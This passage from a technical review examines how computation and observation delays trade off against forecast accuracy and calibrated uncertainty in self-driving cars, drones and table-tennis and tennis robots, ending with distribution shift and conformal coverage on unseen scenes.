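Extra computation is thus easiest to justify where the quick forecast is poor, but it can't remove uncertainty about something the other driver hasn't decided yet. The 107 ms difference between Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble in tests by Cao and colleagues is a delay of this size.

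The true sigma has to fall along with the stated one. If the slower predictor's stated sigma is 0.56 m but its true sigma is still 1 m, the car keeps its speed and its risk rises from 0.1% to about 4%.

### Measuring the cost of delay

Perception researchers used to report accuracy and computing time separately. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) combined them by scoring the software's most recent result at every frame of a video. The test used 24 clips of city driving at 30 frames per second. An accurate object detector that needed 700 ms per frame scored 38.0 out of 100 when the video paused until each result was ready, but 6.2 when the video kept running. A detector that took 31 ms scored 6.0 because it missed most of the smaller objects. The best detector used alone took 57 ms and scored 12.0.

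In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison of predictors in a simulator with dense, interacting traffic. Their planner called the predictor repeatedly while searching through possible futures. They gave the planner 0.03, 0.3 or 1 s to plan each 0.03 s of simulated driving, and ran 50 scenarios per predictor at each time limit. The driving score, from 0 to 1, combines safety, speed and comfort.

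| Predictor | Time per forecast | Score with 0.03 s | Score with 0.3 s | Score with 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (a small neural network) | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (a larger network that uses the map) | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest recorded trajectories | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

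Simple extrapolation beat every learned predictor when the planner had little time, but the learned ones nearly caught up when it had a full second. The simulator waited for the planner at each step, so the test shows the harm from a shallower search more than the harm from stale data. A planner that needs only one forecast per cycle would lose far less by using a 24 ms predictor.

For drones, Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, analysed how latency limits speed. A drone that detects a stationary obstacle at distance $R$, and must move sideways by $r$ with acceleration $a$, can fly no faster than

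$$v_{\max}=\frac{R}{t+2\sqrt{r/a}},$$

where $t$ is the latency. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, work through a case with a range of 2 m, a sideways distance of 0.8 m and an acceleration of 10 m/s². An ordinary camera with a latency of 26 ms allows 3.38 m/s. An event camera, which reports changes in brightness almost as they happen, has a latency of 7 ms and allows 3.49 m/s, only 3% more. The gain is small because the manoeuvre itself takes 0.57 s. At 50 m/s² it would be 7%, so latency matters more to an agile robot. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) extended the formula to include processing time and the time a drone needs to tilt before it can move sideways.

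More recently, in a study of how input resolution affects latency and accuracy, Weng and Yun (2026) delayed the commands of a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator. The system used a network that turns one camera image directly into steering and speed commands. With delays of up to 100 ms, the network completed at least 11 of 12 runs in every configuration. At 200 ms, it completed at most one and collided in at least ten.

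The standard test on a widely used set of 220 CARLA routes does not penalize slow decisions, because it pauses the simulated world during each one. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving score of 80.3 out of 100 on these routes for a system that plans a four-second path ten times a second. A competing system that needs 2.5 s per decision scores 79.3 in the same test. On a real road at 20 m/s, a car using the slower system would travel 50 m between seeing something and acting on it. Closed-loop scores are therefore a poor measure of how well a slow model would drive on a real road, unless the simulated world keeps moving while the model computes.

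### Forecasting to the moment of action

One remedy is to plan for when the command will take effect rather than when the sensor captured the scene. In *Task-Oriented Co-Design of Communication, Computing, and Control for Edge-Enabled Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), the software measures the total delay and sets its prediction horizon to match. If it predicts 300 ms ahead and the command takes effect after 350 ms, the command is only 50 ms out of date.

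Li and colleagues found that such forecasts also change which detector is best. Their score rose from 12.0 to 16.7 when they predicted each detected object's present position and improved the timing of frame processing. A slower detector, which took 93 ms, then became the best choice and raised the score to 17.8.

The forecast has to match the actual delay, which varies. *DaDe* (2022) points out that a detector trained to predict exactly one frame ahead fails when processing takes longer than one frame. Recording the capture time of every observation solves part of this problem by showing how old the data are, but the software still has to estimate how long the remaining steps will take. SWIFT avoids some of that uncertainty by using each result of its slow model, which takes 0.94 s to compute, exactly 1.0 s after the observation.

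Moving the forecast forward must also widen it. If the errors in an object's measured position, speed and acceleration are independent, the variance in one direction after a delay $L$ is

$$\sigma^2(L)=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_v^2L^2+\tfrac14\sigma_a^2L^4 .$$

If a pedestrian's position, velocity and acceleration are estimated with standard deviations of 0.1 m, 0.5 m/s and 1 m/s², the standard deviation of the predicted position is 0.11 m after 100 ms, 0.30 m after 500 ms and 0.71 m after a second. An unknown delay adds an error term equal to the closing speed multiplied by the standard deviation of the delay. At 20 m/s, a delay with a standard deviation of 50 ms adds a term of 1 m. The filter that Li and colleagues use partly accounts for these effects by adding more noise for longer gaps between observations.

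Engineers can check all of these effects at once by measuring forecast errors when the command takes effect, using the real delays from the vehicle's logs. Conformal prediction can then size the prediction regions from those errors. Calibrating on a dataset where each forecast is available instantly would make the regions too small.

This remedy corrects the plan's starting point but doesn't remove the delay. The car still travels a distance $vt$ before it brakes, and a pedestrian who steps out during the computation is missing from the forecast.

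### A coarse forecast first

A predictor can also produce a rough answer at once and improve it if time allows. For example, a constant-velocity forecast is ready in about 1 ms and lets the planner ease off the accelerator. A learned forecast replaces it tens of milliseconds later, if it arrives before the deadline. Algorithms that can stop at any time and return their best answer so far are called anytime algorithms.

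A related approach chooses the amount of computation in advance. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) showed that the best balance between speed and accuracy depends on the scene, and adjusted the balance during driving. *SlackDrive* (2026) picks the most useful setting that fits the current time limit, and its score counts only predictions that finish in time.

Weng and Yun tested such switching with image resolution. Their network used low resolution on open stretches and high resolution near traffic lights, which are small in the image. With delays of 100 ms for low resolution and 150 ms for high, it had no collisions in 12 runs and ran 17 red lights. With low resolution alone, it collided in 3 runs and ran 43 red lights, and with high resolution alone, it collided in 7 runs and ran 18 red lights. The switch relied on perfect knowledge of where the lights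 were, which a map could largely supply. Twelve runs are few, but the difference between 0 and 7 runs with collisions is unlikely to be chance.

The coarse forecast needs its own, wider covariance, calibrated on cases where the better forecast missed its deadline, because that is mainly when the planner will use it. Calibrating it on all recorded scenes is not enough. Gog, Kalra and colleagues (2022) found in *D3* that tracking takes longer as the number of road users grows, so the planner would often rely on the coarse forecast in crowded scenes, which are probably also harder to predict. When the better forecast arrives, the planner can narrow the predicted region again.

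### Deadlines that tighten with danger

Gog and colleagues built software that sets a new deadline as conditions change. It estimates the car's stopping distance from its speed and reaction time, checks how close other road users would be once the car had stopped, and shortens the deadline if they would be too close. Each part of the system then picks the most accurate method that fits its share of the time.

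They compared this with fixed deadlines in two simulated scenes. In one, a person walks out from behind a truck. In the other, the car has to stop behind a partly hidden motorcycle in a traffic jam. The table gives the speed at impact, with zero meaning no collision.

| Deadline | Person behind truck, car at 12 m/s | Traffic jam, car at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 125 ms | 5.2 m/s | 9.5 m/s |
| 200 ms | 0 | 7.7 m/s |
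| 250 ms | 4.3 m/s | 6.1 m/s |
| 400 ms | 6.6 m/s | 0 |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m/s | 0 |
| Changing | 0 | 0 |

No fixed deadline worked in both scenes. The 125 ms setting failed even with the sudden pedestrian, because its detector didn't recognise the person until they were 12 m away, rather than 20 m. A car should therefore respond quickly to a sudden hazard nearby, but take more time to perceive a distant or half-hidden one accurately. At slightly higher speeds, the changing deadline also failed in both scenes.

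Over 50 km of difficult simulated driving, the car had 25 collisions with changing deadlines and 34 with the best fixed deadline, a difference that could be due to chance. When every component ran at fixed intervals long enough for its slowest case, the car had 78 collisions, which is clearly worse.

Each deadline needs a separate calibration because a faster method makes different errors. But a wider covariance can't make up for a person the fast detector hasn't found. The car must also drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which its current detector works reliably. In another example from Gog and colleagues, a car travelling at 17 m/s with a fast detector needs 43 m to stop but detects a pedestrian at only 40 m. With a slower detector, it detects the pedestrian at 72 m and can stop in time, even though it reacts later.

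A faster car has to predict further ahead, and for the predictors that Gog and colleagues measured, computing time grew in proportion to the prediction horizon. If a component misses its deadline, their software passes on an earlier or partial result. After several misses, it can switch to a simple backup mode that brakes or pulls over.

### A separate fast layer

When the main model takes a second or more, deadlines alone aren't enough, and a separate, faster system has to handle sudden events. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* suggests planning about once a second and leaving steering and speed to a faster controller. This helps the car follow its plan, but it helps with a pedestrian who appears after the plan was made only if the controller also receives new observations.

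SWIFT does this with two processors. A large model on one of them analyses the past few seconds of video and updates its result every second. A small model on the other makes a decision every 0.1 s, using the latest camera images and the most recent result from the large model. That result is 1.0 to 1.9 s old when the small model uses it. Wang and colleagues therefore train the large model to anticipate a period $T_p$ that covers both the update interval $T_u$ and the computing time $\tau$:

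$$T_p\ge T_u+\tau .$$

SWIFT uses 2.0 s for an interval of 1.0 s and a computing time of 0.94 s. Hiding the current images from the small model reduced its success in emergency-braking scenes from 88% to 62% and lowered the overall score by 10.8 points. The test may exaggerate the value of those images because the small model had learned to rely on them. SWIFT outputs a path without a covariance, so its results don't show whether a planner could trust the large model's uncertainty after 1.9 s.

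A planner that receives covariances should widen the slow layer's covariances as they age and discard forecasts older than the period they were trained to cover. The fast layer can use a worst-case bound instead, because its data are recent. If a pedestrian can change speed by at most 3 m/s², a constant-velocity forecast from data 0.2 s old is off by at most 6 cm, plus measurement error. With data 1 s old, the bound is 1.5 m, and a car that allowed for that much error everywhere would brake constantly.

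The fast layer must also be allowed to act. In the Tempe crash, the system suppressed braking for one second. That delay was longer than most predictors add, and faster computation would not have removed it.

### Watching for longer

More observation has the same cost as more computation. Suppose a sensor measures a car's position ten times a second with an error of 0.1 m. Fitting a straight line to $n$ measurements, each taken $\delta$ seconds apart with error $\sigma_z$, gives a speed with standard deviation

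$$\sigma_v=\frac{\sigma_z}{\delta}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}} .$$

The speed error is 1.41 m/s with two measurements, 0.71 m/s with three, 0.45 m/s with four and 0.32 m/s with five. For a forecast two seconds ahead, counting only this error, the margin at $k=3.09$ shrinks from 8.7 m with two measurements to 2.8 m with four and 2.0 m with five. But at 13.5 m/s, the self-driving car travels 1.35 m between measurements. Adding the distance it travels from the first measurement to the last gives a total of 10.1 m for two measurements, 7.1 m for three, 6.8 m for four and 7.4 m for five. Four is the best number here because a fifth measurement reduces the margin by only 0.8 m while the car travels another 1.35 m.

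The best number of measurements depends on the sensor and on how steadily the other car moves. If the car changes speed during the observation, older measurements make the estimate worse, and the formula no longer applies. Gog and colleagues include the time for eight sensor readings in their car's reaction time because they consider eight enough for a forecast. At 30 readings a second, that takes about 0.27 s, longer than many of the computing delays engineers try to remove.

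Mandaokar and Rinner measured this waiting time on a drone that dodges thrown balls using radar. Processing one radar frame took 14 ms, but the system waited a median of 61 ms between first tracking the ball and deciding to dodge. The manoeuvre itself took 0.33 s. The drone must start to dodge while the ball is still at least

$$d=r+v_c(t_{\text{process}}+t_{\text{wait}}+t_{\text{evade}})$$

away, where $r$ is the safety radius and $v_c$ the closing speed. At 14.6 m/s, the fastest approach in their flights, waiting adds 0.9 m to this distance and processing 0.2 m. Radar keeps the wait short because it measures speed directly, whereas a camera needs several frames to estimate it. The drone avoided the ball in all 59 trials, 20 of them on a tether, though a failure rate of up to 5% could also produce that result.

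A vehicle can start to slow on the first, wide forecast instead of waiting for a better one. Each new measurement can then narrow the predicted region while the car is already losing speed. This means some unnecessary braking when the hazard turns out to be harmless. A table-tennis robot such as Sony's Ace can likewise start to move early and correct its aim as the ball approaches.

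## Robots that return a ball

A robot playing table tennis has about half a second to choose between waiting and acting. In *LATTE-MV*, Etaat, Kalaria and colleagues (2025) reconstructed professional matches from online video. The ball travelled at 11 m/s on average, and the players hit it every 0.56 s. The robot in their simulations slides along the end of the table at up to 2 m/s, so it can cover at most 1.1 m between hits. If it watches the ball for 0.2 s first, it can cover only 0.7 m, slightly less than the distance from the middle of the table to its side. A smash at 20 m/s crosses the table in about 0.16 s.

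A missed ball is also harmless, so researchers can run hundreds of trials and count the returns. They can't run trials this way when a failure would be a car crash.

### How the ball flies

A ball in flight has no intentions, so physics predicts most of its path. Achterhold, Tobuschat and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box vs. Gray-Box*, write the change in its velocity $v$ as

$$\dot v=-k_d\lVert v\rVert v+k_m(\omega\times v)+g .$$

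The first term is air drag, which grows with the square of the speed. The second is the Magnus effect, which pushes a ball with spin $\omega$ at right angles to both its path and its axis of rotation, so topspin makes the ball dip and sidespin makes it curve. The last term is gravity. For a standard ball, $k_d$ is about 0.12 per metre, so drag decelerates the ball by 12 m/s² at 10 m/s, which is more than the acceleration due to gravity, and by 48 m/s² at 20 m/s.

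The bounce changes both velocity and spin, and Achterhold and colleagues model it with a 6×6 matrix $C$ fitted to recorded bounces:

$$\begin{pmatrix}v^+\\ \omega^+\end{pmatrix}=C\begin{pmatrix}v^-\\ \omega^-\end{pmatrix}.$$

The surface of a ball spinning at 50 revolutions per second moves at 6.3 m/s, more than half the average flight speed. Friction with the table can therefore speed the ball up, slow it down or deflect it sideways.

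Spin causes the most trouble because cameras that record only positions can't measure it directly. With a plausible $k_m$ of 0.004, sidespin of 20 revolutions per second accelerates a 10 m/s ball sideways at 5 m/s². Over 0.3 s that moves the ball 22 cm, more than the width of a racket, and experts can spin the ball eight times as fast. An error in the measured velocity also causes a position error that grows with the time left to the strike, and an error in $k_d$ has four times the effect on the ball's acceleration when the speed doubles.

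Achterhold and colleagues track the ball with an extended Kalman filter, which keeps a mean and a covariance for the ball's position, velocity and spin and for both coefficients, and updates them with each camera measurement. In their tests, a machine launched the balls, and a small network estimated the initial spin from the speeds of the machine's wheels. The median error one second ahead was 10.3 cm for launch positions outside the training data, and errors were much larger without the launch information. Their robot arm returned 29 of 30 balls with the launch information and 26 of 30 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Wheel speeds aren't available in a match against a human, so the robot has to measure the spin or infer it from how the racket moves.

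*High Speed Robotic Table Tennis Swinging Using Lightweight Hardware* (Nguyen, Cancio and Kim, 2025) describes an arm built at MIT that forecasts the ball's path on the assumption that the incoming ball has no spin. The forecast error falls sharply after the bounce, but the bounce comes on average 0.25 s before the strike, and the swing takes 0.5 s. The arm therefore starts to swing before the bounce and replans as the forecast changes. It turns a new observation into new motor commands in 7.5 to 16 ms, and it hit about 88% of the balls thrown to it.

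To keep the swing steady, the arm aims at the average of its last ten predictions. With one prediction per frame at 120 frames per second, these are on average about 37 ms old, which is longer than the whole reaction time. For about 75 ms after the bounce, the average also includes predictions made before it. A filter that used the forecast's covariance could give old predictions less weight as soon as the bounce made them obsolete.

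### Moving before the opponent hits the ball

A robot gains time if it can predict the shot from the opponent's movements. In *Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Table Tennis* (2017), Zhikun Wang, Abdeslam Boularias and colleagues treated the opponent's intention as a hidden variable and used it to improve the play of a simulated robot. Etaat and colleagues note that this and similar work relied on fewer than 1,000 recorded exchanges. In *Role of Uncertainty in Anticipatory Trajectory Prediction for a Ping-Pong Playing Robot* (2023), Rahmanian, Nachuri and colleagues objected that such methods did not give the controller a measure of confidence in each prediction.

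Rahmanian and colleagues recorded about 2,000 hits in four hours of play. For each frame before a hit, their network receives the positions of eight of the opponent's joints, the position and angle of the paddle, and the position of the ball. It outputs three numbers that describe the ball's coming path as seen from above:

$$x=a_1y+b\ \ (y\ge 0),\qquad x=a_2y+b\ \ (y<0),$$

where $x$ is the sideways position and $y$ is the distance from the net, positive on the opponent's side. The second slope allows for the change of direction when a spinning ball bounces, although most balls bounce 10 to 70 cm past the net, where the formula puts the bend. The network ignores height, because the strike point (where the robot has to meet the ball) varies far more from side to side.

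The network's median error in predicting the strike point was 26 cm at 100 ms before the hit and 17 cm at 10 ms before. The robot's paddle had a radius of 8 cm, so these forecasts were accurate enough to start the robot moving but not to guide the stroke. From 100 ms after the hit, the robot instead steered by curves fitted to the ball's observed path.

Rahmanian and colleagues simulated a robot arm on a moving base and limited its early speed according to their confidence in the forecast. The table shows how many balls the paddle reached, regardless of where they went next.

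| Early movement | Right side (101 balls) | Centre (81) | Left side (41) | All (223) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 24 | 144 |
| Full speed | 67 | 59 | 20 | 146 |
| 60% of full speed at first | 70 | 59 | 22 | 151 |

In the last version, the robot moved at 60% of full speed in response to the forecast made 100 ms before the hit, then at full speed in response to the forecast made at the moment of the hit. It made no early move if the predicted strike point was in the central 50 cm of the table. Because these two changes were tested together, the result does not show which of them helped.

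The improvement may be due to chance. The last version gained ten balls on the right and lost three elsewhere compared with no early movement. Even if no other outcomes changed, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. The last version beat full speed by only five balls, an improvement Rahmanian and colleagues call marginal.

Moving early at full speed made the robot worse on the left. When the network's uncertainty was high, it tended to predict the centre or right, where most of the training balls had gone, which sent the robot the wrong way. But the paper reports the smallest forecast errors for the left side, so the labels in one of its tables may be reversed.

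### Why confidence should limit speed

A slower start can help because a robot that sets off in the wrong direction has to stop and come back. Let $q$ be the probability that the predicted direction is right, $u$ the early speed, $V$ the top speed, $a$ the acceleration and $\tau$ the time before the hit. Compared with a robot that waits for the hit, the average head start is

$$q\left(u\tau+\frac{uV-u^2}{a}\right)-(1-q)\left(u\tau+\frac{uV}{a}\right).$$

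The simulated base had a top speed of 1.1 m/s and an acceleration of 15 m/s². With 0.1 s before the hit, moving at full speed gains 11 cm if the direction is right and loses 19 cm if it is wrong. At 60% of full speed, the robot gains 8.5 cm or loses 11.4 cm. It should therefore wait if $q$ is below 57%, move at 60% speed if $q$ is between 57% and 76%, and move at full speed above that. (This ignores the movement of the arm itself and assumes that the robot has to go some distance.)

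The robot thus needs a calibrated probability for the direction more than an accurate strike point. Rahmanian and colleagues similarly argue that if the ball will arrive 25 cm to the right, a forecast of 75 cm to the right is much better than one of 25 cm to the left, although both are wrong by 50 cm.

### Why the usual estimates failed

Rahmanian and colleagues first tried to estimate the uncertainty of each hit separately, but none of their three methods tracked the actual errors. One method used the spread of an ensemble's predictions, and another used a model that predicted the error from similar recorded hits. Both gave values close to 25 cm, roughly the network's average error, for easy and difficult hits.

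The third method, conformal prediction, gave intervals about 130 cm wide on a table about 150 cm wide. Rahmanian and colleagues attribute this width to the caution required by the method's mathematical guarantee, but inaccurate forecasts seem a more likely cause. If errors are Gaussian and average 25 cm, a correct 95% interval is 123 cm wide. The intervals may therefore have been about the right width for forecasts too inaccurate to narrow down the strike point.

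The time left before the hit worked better, because the median error fell almost in a straight line as the hit approached. Rahmanian and colleagues therefore made confidence inversely proportional to that time, and chose the speeds by testing different values on separate data. This measure is the same for every hit, so the robot always starts slowly and speeds up on the same schedule. The measure can't identify shots that an opponent reveals early.

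### More data and a clearer gain

Etaat and colleagues, from the same Berkeley group, had far more data. They extracted 73,222 exchanges from about 800 hours of video and trained five networks on separate parts of the data. The forecast is the average of the five networks' predictions, and the disagreement between them sets the relative size of the conformal interval in each of three directions. The three intervals form a box. If each is an 85% interval, the box is guaranteed to contain the ball at least 55% of the time, and it contained the ball in 65% of test cases.

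The robot uses the box to choose where to go before the hit:

1. It calculates a box for each future moment of the ball's flight.
2. It finds the first moment by which it could reach every point in that moment's box.
3. It moves towards the centre of that box, but shifts its target 10% of the way back to its normal waiting position.

In simulation, this raised the return rate from 49.9% to 59.0%. A robot that knew the ball's path in advance reached 64.5%, so the forecast provided about 60% of the possible gain. With 1,000 test exchanges, the improvement is too large to be chance. However, the simulated robot knew the ball's exact path as soon as the opponent hit it, so the test leaves out errors in spin and bounce.

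The forecast was still vague when it mattered most. Among balls that passed more than 75 cm from the centre, the box covered most of the table for 81% of those on the right and 58% of those on the left. When the box favoured one side, it was the correct side about nine times in ten, which by the calculation above would justify moving at full speed.

Etaat and colleagues also varied when the robot made its forecast.

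| Forecast made before the hit | Return rate with the forecast | Return rate with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 57.3% | 62.1% |
| 0.2 s | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| 0.4 s | 58.4% | 65.2% |

An earlier start always helped with perfect foresight, but with the real forecast the gain levelled off after 0.2 s, probably because the loss of forecast accuracy offset the benefit of the extra time. The differences between the three forecast times are small enough to be due to chance.

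This is good evidence for anticipation but weaker evidence for using uncertainty, because Etaat and colleagues did not test a robot that followed the central forecast and ignored the box. The nearest comparison is between different shifts towards the waiting position. The return rate was lower with no shift (55.6%) and with a 50% shift (54.4%) than with the 10% shift, so a little hedging seems to help.

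The data also leave out many winning shots. The reconstruction requires a racket hit at both ends of the ball's flight, so it can lose the last shot of a rally if the opponent doesn't reach the ball. The measured coverage therefore applies mainly to balls that a professional managed to touch, and it could be lower for the most difficult shots.

### Sony's Ace

Ace, which Sony AI described in *Nature* in April 2026, has more time to return the ball because its sensing is fast. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), nine ordinary cameras locate the ball 200 times a second to within millimetres. Three event cameras measure its spin up to 700 times a second, so Ace does not have to estimate spin, which caused Achterhold and colleagues the most difficulty. The total latency is 20.2 ms, compared with about 230 ms for elite players. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*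 gives 10.2 ms for perception alone.

The fastest ball that Ace can return travels at 19.6 m/s. Ignoring drag, it covers 40 cm in 20.2 ms and 4.5 m, more than the length of the table, in 230 ms. Ace can therefore see where such a ball is going before it moves, whereas a human player has to start moving sooner.

Fast and precise sensing also makes the forecast sharper. Suppose a robot fits a straight line to 50 ms of measurements and predicts where the ball will be 0.4 s later. The error in the estimated speed shifts the prediction by about 0.8 cm if the robot takes 200 measurements a second with errors of 1 mm, and by about 11 cm if it takes 60 a second with errors of 1 cm. This source of uncertainty is nearly negligible only with the faster, more precise sensors.

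A learned policy turns these measurements into joint movements and can adjust the swing 1,000 times a second. Sony AI trained it entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and is adjusted to increase its reward. A second network, the critic, scored the actions using perfect information about the simulated ball, while the policy received only the kind of sensor data it would have in a match.

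Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* reports that in April 2025 Ace beat three of five elite players and lost to both professionals, winning one game against them. That December, it won one of two matches against professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace beat seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, including Miyuu Kihara, who was ranked 26th in the world that June.

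### Playing without a stated uncertainty

Sony AI's descriptions of Ace give no covariance, prediction region or probability for the ball's path. The software may calculate one internally, but the published evidence of Ace's success does not depend on showing that such an estimate is calibrated.

A learned policy can allow for uncertainty without stating it. Ideally, reinforcement learning finds the action $u$ with the highest average reward $R$ for each set of sensor readings $o$:

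$$\pi(o)=\arg\max_u \mathbb{E}\left[R\mid o,u\right].$$

The average covers every simulated ball that could have produced those readings, weighted by how often it occurred. If the ball could be 3 cm to either side, a stroke that works for both positions gets more reward than one that works only for the more likely position. The policy therefore learns to hedge, by an amount that depends on the simulator's noise and physics. If these are wrong, the policy can be overconfident. It also outputs no probability that an engineer could compare with outcomes.

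Peter Dürr, who leads the engineering, says Ace's simulator overestimated the drag on very fast shots, so real balls dropped later than predicted. The team discovered this only when stronger opponents hit harder smashes. A 10% error in $k_d$ changes the ball's acceleration by 1.2 m/s² at 10 m/s but by 4.8 m/s² at 20 m/s, so tests at moderate speeds could easily miss it. With a stated covariance, engineers could have checked whether errors on fast shots were larger than it implied.

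Low latency also helps with events that can't be usefully predicted. Nature Asia's summary of the paper mentions Ace's quick reactions to balls that bounce off the net. Before such a ball touches the net, a calibrated forecast would have to cover a large part of the table. After the bounce, Ace can measure the new path and change its swing.

Ace therefore weakens any general claim that a fast robot needs calibrated forecasts to perform well. But the case for them is different on the road because a car can't change its motion as quickly as a racket. For a car travelling at 13.5 m/s and braking at 6 m/s², cutting the reaction time from 0.5 s to 0.02 s would shorten the stopping distance from 22 m to 15.5 m. The car would still need more than two seconds to stop, and a pedestrian can decide to cross in that time. Ace's developers can also judge its hidden uncertainty by counting missed balls,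 whereas a car's developers need evidence before collisions happen.

### Humanoids that keep revising the strike point

Robots that carry their own cameras get less precise measurements, so uncertainty is harder to ignore. *SMASH* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a humanoid that plays table tennis, even outdoors, using only cameras on its body. It detects the ball 60 times a second, predicts the position, velocity and time of the strike, and revises all three as the ball approaches.

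Its Kalman filter gives distant sightings less weight. If the camera is $d$ metres from the ball, the filter assumes a measurement variance of

$$r(d)=R_{\text{base}}(1+\beta d),$$

where $\beta$ sets how fast the variance grows. In one dimension, a filter with a current variance of $P$ moves its estimate a fraction $P/(P+r)$ of the way towards the new measurement. If $P$ is 4 cm², that fraction is 80% when $r$ is 1 cm² and 50% when $r$ is 4 cm². The formula is simple compared with the real errors of a stereo camera, which lie mainly along the line of sight and whose variance normally grows with the fourth power of distance.

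Ren and colleagues tested versions of the system with 20 balls each.

| Version | Average strike-point error | Balls hit | Balls returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 3.5 cm | 19 | 13 |
| Same variance at every distance | 4.4 cm | 16 | 7 |
| No bounce in the filter | 12.7 cm | 17 | 12 |

The fall from 13 returns to 7 suggests that the changing variance matters, although chance would produce a difference that large about one time in nine. Removing the bounce more than tripled the error but reduced the returns by only one. The error is an average over all predictions before the strike, and observations after the bounce probably corrected the worst predictions in time. So for a robot that keeps revising its aim, the average error is a poor predictor of whether it will return the ball.

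Ren and colleagues trained the robot's controller with random errors in the target position, velocity and time, and made those errors shrink as the simulated strike approached. The controller does not receive the filter's covariance, but this training taught it to handle rough targets early and precise ones late, much like the timetable of Rahmanian and colleagues. In separate tests, the physical robot returned 12 of 20 balls with its own cameras and 18 of 20 with an external motion-capture system, so better sensing would probably help more than further training.

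Some decisions have to be final before the ball arrives. In *TaskNPoint*, Werner, Demler and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to hit tennis balls with a few distinct strokes, such as a forehand or a backhand with a step. The robot compares the predicted path with the usual contact point of each stroke and picks the closest match. Once the predicted time to contact is shorter than the stroke's duration, the robot commits to that stroke and starts the swing, but it keeps updating the target point until contact. If a backhand takes 0.6 s, for example, a large enough forecast error 0.6 s before contact can commit the robot to the wrong stroke, while a smaller error can still be corrected during the swing.

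The robot hit all 20 balls thrown at up to 4 m/s, but only 9 of 20 at 4 to 8 m/s. Werner and colleagues trace most failures on the physical robot to imprecise estimates of the ball's path. Their flight model includes gravity and bounces but no drag. At 8 m/s, drag slows an ordinary tennis ball by about 1.3 m/s², which shifts its position by 16 cm in half a second, compared with 4 cm at 4 m/s. The missing drag could explain part of the lower hit rate, although faster balls also leave less time for corrections. The training varied the target point but always gave the robot its exact position. Werner and colleagues suggest including the estimator's errors in future training.

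## How the estimates hold up on new data and on public roads

Sony's engineers did not discover that their simulator misjudged drag until stronger opponents hit harder shots. A trajectory predictor's uncertainty estimates can likewise be wrong in unfamiliar traffic, because engineers measure calibration on recordings and the result applies only to traffic that resembles them. Researchers call a difference between the recordings and the traffic "distribution shift".

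A moderate shift in the data can greatly reduce coverage. If Gaussian position errors are 50% larger in a new city, regions that used to contain 95% of true positions contain only 74%. A shift can also be concentrated in a few cases. Suppose nine cases in ten are like the old ones, and the tenth is of a new kind for which the regions contain the true position only half the time. Overall coverage falls only from 95% to 90.5%, but the miss rate almost doubles, and more than half of the misses involve the new kind.

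### Which assumptions fail

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. A new city usually breaks this condition because its cases come from a different distribution. For example, it may have more junctions, so cars turn more often. Engineers can correct for that by giving recorded turns more weight in the calibration, if they know how much more common turns are. But if drivers in the new city also turn differently, such as by cutting corners, reweighting the old recordings will not help, and the engineers need new ones.

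Rare behaviour doesn't necessarily break exchangeability. Suppose one road user in 1,000 does something that the predictor always gets wrong, both in the calibration data and on the road. The 95% regions still contain 95% of true positions on average, even though they never contain this road user's. Conformal prediction guarantees this average, not 95% coverage for every type of behaviour. The guarantee fails only if the behaviour is more common on the road than in the source of the calibration data. Engineers may not discover the behaviour in advance, since a random set of 1,000 calibration cases has a 37% chance of containing no example of it.

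Rain or a dirty lens makes the positions that the predictor receives noisier, so its errors come from a different distribution than on the clear days of the calibration set. This shift can start in the middle of a drive. Enlarging the regions helps with noise, but not with a person or hazard that the sensors miss, because an undetected object has no forecast and so no region.

Zoox has reported two problems of this kind. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) says that on 20 June 2026 an empty car drove into an active fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, then braked hard while trying to steer away. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) says that when a car is stopped or barely moving next to a person lying on the ground, the software could lose track of the person and start to drive.

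When people react to the vehicle, its motion affects the distribution of its own prediction errors. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a pedestrian who stops because a robot has come too close. They write the distribution of other people's paths as $\mathcal D(x)$, where $x$ is the robot's own path. Recordings made without the robot, or with a different planner, come from another distribution, which breaks exchangeability. The pedestrians' reactions also violate a separate assumption in Lindemann and colleagues' safety guarantee, that the robot's motion does not affect pedestrians.

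A software update can make a calibration outdated. If a new planner merges more assertively, other drivers will brake more often, and the prediction errors recorded with the old planner will no longer be representative. Changing the size of the prediction regions can have the same effect, because larger regions keep the car further from people, who then react to it less.

### How much calibration worsened on unseen scenes

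Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues measured the loss for DSTIGCN, one of the pedestrian predictors in their planning tests. They first trained and tested it on different parts of the same scene, then trained it on three scenes and tested it on the fourth. The table gives the average gap between stated and actual coverage, with the same-scene result before the arrow and the new-scene result after it.

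| Test scene | Usual training (NLL) | Training for calibration |
|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.157 → 0.274 | 0.060 → 0.183 |
| HOTEL | 0.073 → 0.150 | 0.067 → 0.088 |
| ZARA | 0.089 → 0.103 | 0.071 → 0.144 |
| UNIV | 0.111 → 0.255 | 0.026 → 0.191 |
| Average | 0.109 → 0.196 | 0.056 → 0.152 |

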